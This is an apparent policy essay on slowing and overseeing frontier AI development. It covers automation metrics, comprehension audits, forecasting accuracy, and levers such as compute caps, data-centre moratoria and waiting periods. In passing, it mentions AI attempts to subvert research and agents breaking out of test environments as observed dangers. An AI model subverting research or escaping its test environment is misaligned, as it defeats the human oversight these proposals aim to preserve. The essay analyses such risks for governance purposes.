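Tracking AI research would mean following ideas through several channels at once. Papers are the most visible. *CHIMERA* (2025) uses a language model to extract combinations of ideas from AI papers, such as coordinating drones by copying flocks of birds. A regulator could use such a database to study how the field has developed, but it contains only combinations that researchers have already described, and companies keep much of their best work private. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted that outsiders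 struggle to tell how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the frontier laboratories.

Staff who change jobs carry ideas between companies, even when the companies publish nothing. The eight researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 had all left Google by 2023, several of them to start AI companies. Frontier companies' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, so many of their current staff arrived recently. An employer can forbid new recruits to bring documents with them, but they may still remember which experiments failed at their previous company.

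Progress also spreads through open weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can run the model, study it and train it further. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can work without access to the second model's weights. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute used in BERT's original training run. Distillation may also help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months with less compute.

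Followers can improve their efficiency faster than leaders do because they can use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached halves every two months. This figure is a poor guide to the speed of the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. But it means that followers would still have plenty of room to advance if the frontier slowed down.

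A result can also be harmless when it appears and matter only later. The Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation. Ho adds the examples of training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it to reason before it answers. Both would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, but they became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A regulator reviewing these ideas when they were new would have needed to foresee the models that would later use them.

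### Measuring automation inside companies

A regulator could monitor how research is changing as AI takes over more of it, rather than follow individual ideas. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, ranging from benchmark tests and staff surveys to company spending records. The metrics cover the extent of automation, the speed of progress and the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

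Several of the metrics would be fairly easy for a company to collect, but each has a weakness:

| Metric | Possible warning sign | Another explanation or a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of human researchers | It falls | A company can automate heavily and still hire |
| Use of compute | More goes to running AI for internal work | The AI's output may be of little use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises | Chip prices and salaries also affect it |
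| AI permission lists | AI may take more actions without human approval | The lists give what AI may do, not what it does |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | The company records more of them | Better monitoring also finds more |

Because of such weaknesses, Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, a company's use of AI for more high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if the company were also finding more defects in AI-generated work. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals, so that companies need not reveal commercial secrets.

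Public data are still poor. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. They quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is hard to interpret without a starting point, because the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

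Figures a company selects itself can also mislead. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's assessment that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The metrics would show a regulator how much research AI is doing, but not which results will matter. They also don't specify how much is too risky. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, ask what value would indicate too much risk. They report that, as of August, Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. That figure doesn't show whether 26% is safe or whether 50% would be dangerous.

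### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and questions the team behind it, who must explain the work without help from AI. Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done. The team needs only good familiarity with the findings, and it doesn't have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field knows.

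If the team fails, it must stop developing that contribution, and the company may not release anything that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release models and force the company to withdraw affected releases.

Some evidence supports the underlying worry. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and did not work much faster on average.

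Auditors could detect a widespread problem by checking a sample. Suppose a company produces 400 contributions a year, its staff don't understand a fifth of them, and auditors examine 20 at random. The chance that all 20 pass is about 1%. But any given dangerous contribution has a 95% chance of not being examined, so auditors would need to choose the most important work deliberately. They would also need enough expertise to recognise a rehearsed answer, and few people with that expertise work outside the companies.

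The audits could slow development without anyone having to measure its speed. If AI agents produced research faster than people could learn to explain it, a company would have to hold some of it back to pass. The audits would do less about the way ideas combine, because engineers might fully understand a training method they developed and still not know what another team or company could build with it.

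## How far can the course of AI research be predicted?

Nobody can know in advance what AI researchers will discover. Forecasters can estimate how fast AI will improve over the next year or two, but recent estimates have often been wrong, and most were too low.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. His targets included Marxism, which he took to claim that history follows laws towards a known end. His argument has three steps:

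1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover.
3. So nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, since part of it depends on those discoveries.

Karl Popper held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results, according to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone who could describe next year's best training method in enough detail to use it would already have the method. An AI system that did a year's research in a week would face the same limit, because it couldn't know that week's results in advance.

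The argument applies to what researchers will discover, not how quickly. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster can expect AI training to become about three times as efficient in a year without knowing how researchers will do it.

Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to observe, but he warned against treating them as laws. A trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats its movements. AI research depends on investors, chip factories and, increasingly, AI itself, all of which are changing quickly.

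A law limiting the pace of AI development would change the conditions behind current forecasts. Forecasters now extend trends from years when companies could buy as much compute as they could afford, so these trends don't show how fast the same companies would improve their systems under a limit. A regulator needs conditional forecasts, such as how quickly efficiency would grow if training compute stayed constant. Popper thought most predictions in natural science take this if-then form.

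### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy and drew on Popper, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996) recounts his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but so much depends on cars that change is difficult.

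Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. If such a decision is wrong, people find out quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list some of his practical advice, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding large fixed costs. They also describe the obstacles he saw: competition that narrows the range of options, experts who defend a favoured technology, and projects that are large, slow to build and dependent on special infrastructure.

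Frontier AI has most of these features. Companies spend billions of dollars on data centres and compete to improve similar models. They may also create what Collingridge called a "hedging circle". In his energy example, planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand then rises as forecast. Extra data centres could have the same effect if cheap computing power encouraged businesses to rely on AI.

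Pacing would make some decisions easier to correct. If companies improved their models in smaller steps, they could find a fault in one model before using it to build the next, and before many customers depended on it. A government can also lift a pace limit fairly easily, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

Slowing frontier AI development would not stop existing models from becoming entrenched. Businesses might build them even more deeply into their work if they expected no better model soon. A pace limit is easy to undo, but an unnecessary one would be hard to recognise as a mistake because nobody would see the progress it had prevented.

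Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that people can't know how much to spend on it unless they can predict harm to some extent. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. When people know almost nothing about a technology, Croy recommends trying a variety of approaches, including some that are easy to reverse. He thinks slow development is justified once experience makes the dangers reasonably predictable. On that view, the case for pacing is stronger for dangers researchers have already observed, such as agents breaking out of test environments, than for unknown dangers.

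Some AI risks may also be easier to govern than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies have tended to manage risks from research itself better than risks from technology in use, and have struggled with broad, loosely defined capabilities. This suggests that automated AI research inside a few companies would be easier to govern than the effects of general-purpose AI on society.

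### How predictable are other technologies?

Popper's argument leaves open how well trends predict the speed of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a technology's cost falls less than expected one year, later years don't automatically make up the difference.

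For each technology, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in a past year, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. In their model, the expected squared error grows with:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from errors in the estimated trend, which matter more in longer forecasts. With m = 5, the typical error is about three times as large after five years as after one, and nine times as large after twenty. The actual errors grew at about this rate but were larger overall than the simplest model predicted, because shocks tended to carry over from one year to the next.

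The method can give useful odds. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Faster-improving technologies were less predictable, though. A rough calculation shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as one estimate discussed earlier suggests, and that the relationship Farmer and Lafond found between speed and uncertainty also holds for AI. With five years of data, the simple model gives:

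| Years ahead | Central forecast of total efficiency gain | Range containing about two-thirds of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 1.2- to 7.7-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold | 2.2- to 38-fold |
| 5 | 243-fold | 16- to 3,600-fold |

A regulator could use these figures to plan a year ahead, but the five-year range is too wide for setting a limit. The calculation also extrapolates beyond the data, since even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology studied, improved more slowly than the rate used here. Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than capabilities, and they left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether an established trend will continue than of whether a new one will begin.

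Another uncertainty is whether progress depends on time or on activity. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall at a steady rate over time, while under Wright's law they fall as people produce more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Past cost data therefore do little to show whether progress would slow if companies did less, which is what someone designing a pace limit most needs to know.

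### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

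| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 but which cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends. The group's median forecast was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm. The comparison favours the algorithm somewhat, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

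Forecasters can learn from such mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, organised from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

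Most forecasts were still too low in 2026. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

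Progress in mathematics was more surprising. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, found by its AI agents. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one.

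Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For example, the scenario had models scoring 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Since *AI 2027* was an unusually fast scenario, progress at three-quarters of its pace was still fast.

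Forecasts of when AI will reach a goal are especially sensitive to errors in the estimated rate of progress. If progress is twice as fast as expected, a goal forecast to take thirty years takes fifteen. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the growth of effective compute to estimate when AI would match human abilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she correctly identified the main source of progress, but her central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

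### Forecasting an acceleration

A change in the rate of progress is harder to forecast than its continuation. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

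The two groups nearly agreed about one possible warning sign. If tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. They disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability above 18%. The superforecasters put each below 0.5%, and the difference remained even assuming a threefold acceleration. With so few participants, one or two people could shift these medians considerably.

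METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which surprised both METR and other specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Earlier in the year, Todd had also judged that AI was probably not yet making researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

METR's figure is not exactly comparable with Greenblatt's forecast, because it includes the effects of causes other than AI and its plausible range begins at 1.3. It also doesn't settle the 2025 question, which was about a larger change in a different measure, and that change has until 2029 to happen. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The company's access to its own unreleased models may have been more useful than outsiders' skill at forecasting.

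### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI may soon make forecasting cheaper, though not necessarily better. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. The professionals won four earlier quarterly comparisons by large margins, but Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a near-tie on more recent questions. A regulator could therefore use AI to update thousands of forecasts every day.

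Such results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that these comparisons include questions about podcast rankings and professional chess players' ratings. On ForecastBench, another test of AI forecasters, most questions with known answers are short-range, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding fault with such tests, but any test has this problem until its longer-range questions have answers.

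Forecasters who are accurate on short-range questions may not be accurate about the largest risks either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so picking the best short-term forecasters would not have shown whose risk estimates were right.

Politics also makes prediction difficult. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that people with good records of predicting AI have mostly been right about technology and much less often about politics and culture. The effect of a law governing the pace of AI development would depend on politics and culture as well as technology, because companies and governments would react to it.

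### Rules for an uncertain future

A government could slow AI on a fixed schedule, when tests detect a specified capability, or whenever officials decide that the danger is high enough. Each approach depends on a different prediction:

| Approach | What someone has to predict | If progress is faster than expected | If progress is slower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | When AI will reach a dangerous level | Limits start too late or allow too much | Limits hold back safe work |
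| Capability trigger | Which ability signals danger, and how soon danger follows | The warning is too short | The trigger stays unused |
| Standing power to slow down | Whether officials will recognise the danger and act | Officials may act too late | Officials may act without need |

A fixed schedule is the easiest to understand, and companies can plan for it, but it relies most on a forecast. In early 2025, the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people 50 minutes. METR found then that this task length was doubling every seven months, a rate at which models would manage month-long tasks in about four and a half years. At the more recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would do so in a little over two years. A government that had scheduled limits for late 2029 based on the first forecast might need them in mid-2027.

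Scheduling a limit on compute still requires predicting research progress, just as setting a date does. Suppose a law lets training compute double every year because its drafters expect efficiency to double too. Effective compute would grow 64-fold in three years if they were right, but 216-fold if efficiency tripled every year.

A capability trigger adjusts to the actual speed of progress, so nobody has to predict a date, but it still has to come early enough for people to respond. If models become dangerous at a horizon of 1,000 hours and regulators need a year to prepare, a trigger at about 300 hours gives them that year as long as horizons grow 3.3-fold a year. If horizons grow tenfold a year instead, regulators get only about six months. Setting the trigger at 100 hours would restore the full year, but at the slower rate it would impose limits almost a year too soon.

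Regulators could also base a trigger on the wrong indicator. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic's assessment of automated research for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A trigger that waited for full automation would miss that acceleration. Lawmakers also cannot specify tests many years ahead. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for 2027 models, because nobody had yet built tests hard enough for them.

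A standing power to slow development requires the least foresight. Officials could use it to respond to a discovery that nobody had predicted, which Popper's argument gives them good reason to expect. But they would still have to recognise the danger, and in 2026 an acceleration surprised even the people who measured it. An official who thought the warnings were exaggerated might never use the power, and one who was hostile to a company might use it as punishment. Officials would also be slow to act unless the government already had inspectors, access to company data and a clear legal procedure.

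Combining an early trigger with a limited power to slow AI development would reduce some of these weaknesses. The trigger could start an investigation, and officials could then impose a temporary limit that expired unless new evidence supported it. This would follow Collingridge's advice, since an unnecessary slowdown would end by itself. But the limit might also expire during a real emergency if officials failed to renew it. Keeping the limit until officials lifted it would avoid that danger, but an unnecessary slowdown could then last for years.

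## Which levers could slow the frontier, and how would each work?

No government can limit progress itself. A pace law has to limit something that progress depends on, such as chips, training runs or the use of AI in research. The main proposals differ in what they limit and who would check it:

| Lever | What it limits | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | New data centres or new chips | Energy officials, monitors at chip factories |
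| Training cap | The operations in one training run | Inspectors at data centres |
| Compute shares | The part of its compute that a company spends on research | Auditors inside the company |
| Age rule | The age of the models that assist AI research | Auditors who review what models do |
| Waiting period | The use of a brand-new model to improve the next one | A government agency, embedded evaluators |
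| Safety threshold | More capable models without matching safety | A government agency |
| Risk cap | The estimated risk from each company | A panel of independent assessors |
| Research restrictions | Work on better training methods and chips | Inspectors who interview researchers |

### Fewer data centres and chips

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025 and introduced a bill the following March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

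The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to govern AI and data centres. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment, and let local communities refuse them.

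The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. The second test doesn't depend on whether the site is used for AI, so it could stop work on a scientific supercomputer, but inspectors wouldn't have to find out what the chips are doing. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. This lever is probably the easiest to check, because a building that uses as much power as a small town is hard to hide.

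The bill would also act slowly, because existing data centres would keep running and companies could move chips from serving customers to training. A company that uses a fifth of its compute for training could raise that share to four-fifths, a fourfold increase equal to about a year's growth at the recent rate. After that, faster progress would have to come from better methods, which the bill does not restrict.

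The main objection to Sanders's proposal is that companies would build elsewhere. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that Alexander Berger, head of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, called it "such a bad idea" because roughly the same capacity would appear abroad and weaken the United States. Holly Elmore of the campaign group Pause AI replied that anyone who thinks AI could destroy humanity should welcome a proposal not to build it immediately. The bill partly addresses Berger's objection by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, but those countries could still buy chips that American export rules don't cover.

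A second weakness is that most of the conditions for ending the moratorium have little to do with frontier risk. Congress might meet them while AI was becoming more dangerous, or fail to meet them because of a dispute over union jobs. Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

Governments could also limit the production of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would permit a yearly ceiling on production, high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, so monitors would have few factories to watch. The ceiling would not affect chips that companies already own.

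### Caps on training compute

A training cap limits how many operations a developer may use to train one model. The same draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not legally repeat its training.

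To enforce the cap, Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Their treaty aims at a long halt, but a government could instead set a higher cap and raise it on a schedule. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring equipment as stopping it.

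A compute cap immediately rules out the largest training runs, but better training methods weaken it over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes just over 10²⁴ operations today, then after a little over four years at the slower rate, a developer could train its equal with fewer than 10²² operations, which is below the level that requires any approval. At the faster rate, this would take about 13 months. The faster figure describes followers catching up rather than progress at the frontier, but it is relevant because a developer can evade the cap by matching a model that already exists.

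Developers could also get round the cap by splitting one large run among many small, unmonitored clusters, or by giving a modest model more computing time to answer, which adds capability after training. A regulator could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but it would then have to inspect far more operators.

A cap on compute might also slow the invention of better methods, since researchers need compute for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have stayed within various limits.

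About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible even if no researcher could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100 chips would have had much the same effect. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop, or one 25,000th of the treaty's cap. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware, since researchers could test them only on many chips at once.

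The study counts innovations without weighing them, so losing half of them might remove much more or much less than half of the progress. It also leaves out failed experiments, unpublished methods and most of the later work that shows whether an idea holds up in large models, so it understates the computing power that research required. However, researchers under a cap would waste less and look for ideas that suit small machines.

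Algorithmic research is also using more compute. Among innovations that required a significant number of operations, the operations used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical one will take about 10²⁴ operations in 2028, so Barnett's 2025 study concludes that limits near that level might slow algorithmic progress by then. A limit on each training run would still restrict research little, because the 10²⁴ operations would be spread across a whole set of experiments. To slow research, a government would have to limit a laboratory's total compute.

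### Shares for customers and safety research

AI Futures Project proposes limiting how companies divide their compute rather than how much they have. Companies would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause, which the group sees as a simple stopgap until better rules are ready.

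Independent auditors with the same kind of access as employees would check the shares. They would also have to check that work counted as serving customers was not producing training data for the company. For example, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models, then buy the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or to train on their customers' data.

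The publication rule is meant to help with the difficulty auditors may have in telling safety research from capabilities research. If a company has to publish the code and results, it gains little from disguising capabilities research as safety research, because it pays for the compute while its competitors share the benefit. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models, since publication would reveal how those models work. The group suggests starting with 5% and allowing some redactions, then raising the share to 25% if the published work improves safety without adding much to capabilities.

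The immediate slowdown could be large. Suppose a company now uses 60% of its compute for research and training, and the rule leaves it with the equivalent of 10%, including the 5% that the group assumes safety research would contribute to capabilities. Under a rough formula used by METR's Thomas Kwa, in which research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.45, research would run about 45% as fast as before.

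The slowdown wouldn't last if the company's total compute kept growing fourfold a year. After about 16 months, ten per cent of the larger total would equal the company's original research compute, and research compute would then keep growing as fast as it did before the law. Companies would also have a new reason to buy chips. The rule would therefore need either regular tightening or a limit on total compute. AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

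In the group's projections, the rule begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. Members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The members agree on slowing sharply at that point but disagree about doing so today. Starting earlier would delay the milestone but lengthen the dangerous period after it by less than waiting would. All members favour trials now, especially of a 5–20% safety share.

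### Keeping new models out of research

AI Futures Project instead proposes a rule that only models that finished training at least nine months ago may assist AI research. Companies could train and sell new models as before, and their human researchers could work without limit.

Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. Some cases would be hard, such as a model that repairs software used by both researchers and the sales team. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop them if companies abused them. The rule also needs a firm definition of when training ends. If later updates didn't restart the nine-month period, a company could declare a model finished early and keep improving it during that time.

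According to the group's model, the age rule would allow faster progress than the compute shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. It would also have the greatest effect if AI sped up research dramatically. Someone who doubts that this will happen can therefore accept the rule as a precaution, expecting it to slow progress little.

Amodei's waiting period works on the same principle but is much shorter. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Safety work could begin at once, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that human researchers would have time to examine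 the new model's properties.

Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait for every model that advances the frontier. According to Diario TI, Amodei calls it an experiment and admits that it is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

A simple example shows how much time such waits could add. Suppose AI speeds up research so much that each generation takes half as long as the one before, starting at six months. If the wait adds fully to each cycle, and a 75-day wait stands for the middle of Amodei's range, the generations take this many months:

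| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Total | 11.8 | 14.6 | 26.6 |

A 75-day wait in each generation lengthens the first by about 40% but makes the sixth take 14 times as long as it would without the wait. It also limits a company to about five generations a year, whereas the time per generation would otherwise keep shrinking towards zero.

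The example overstates how much the rule would slow development, because a company could keep working with its previous model during each wait. If each model does research twice as fast as its predecessor, as the halving cycles imply, and researchers always use the newest model the rule allows, six generations would take about 13 months with 14-day waits, 18 months with 75-day waits, and 28 months under the nine-month rule.

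Häggström, who wants companies to stop building frontier AI altogether, finds the 14 days almost too feeble to discuss. If AI passes beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations, he argues, six waits of 14 days would gain humanity 84 days, and only if no other progress happened during them. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, and now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

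Amodei defends the wait by arguing that even a short one keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. In his essay, Amodei also argues that voluntary steps spread to other companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it.

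Häggström's arithmetic is correct and matches the gap of almost three months between the first two columns of the table. Two weeks may be enough to notice that a new model behaves strangely, but hardly enough to find out why and fix it. The experiment is useful mainly as a test of whether a company can keep its best model away from its own researchers at all. A law with a 60-day minimum and an agency ready to extend it would slow development far more, particularly if AI research became very fast.

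### Making safety keep up with capability

The last of the five elements in Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a capability threshold without an equivalent improvement in safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to compute caps. A qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, would set the thresholds. The essay gives no values for them.

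The rest of his outline would supply the evidence. Companies' risk assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and embedded evaluators would work somewhat like bank supervisors. The law would apply only to frontier companies and would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. A company that complied could still be sued for negligence.

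In an earlier framework from June, Anthropic proposed covering companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic already expected to replace the compute test with a capability test, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

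A threshold rule slows progress only when safety lags behind capability. If developers can reach the next threshold in three months but need five to make the model safe, they advance every five months. If AI then helps them finish the safety work in two months, the rule no longer slows them. The rule is therefore less wasteful than a fixed delay, but much harder to apply. Researchers have imperfect indices of capability, but no comparable scale that an agency could use to check that safety had improved by the same amount. The agency would also have to decide whether to block a training run before anyone knew how capable the model would be.

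OpenAI published a similar plan on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

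perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

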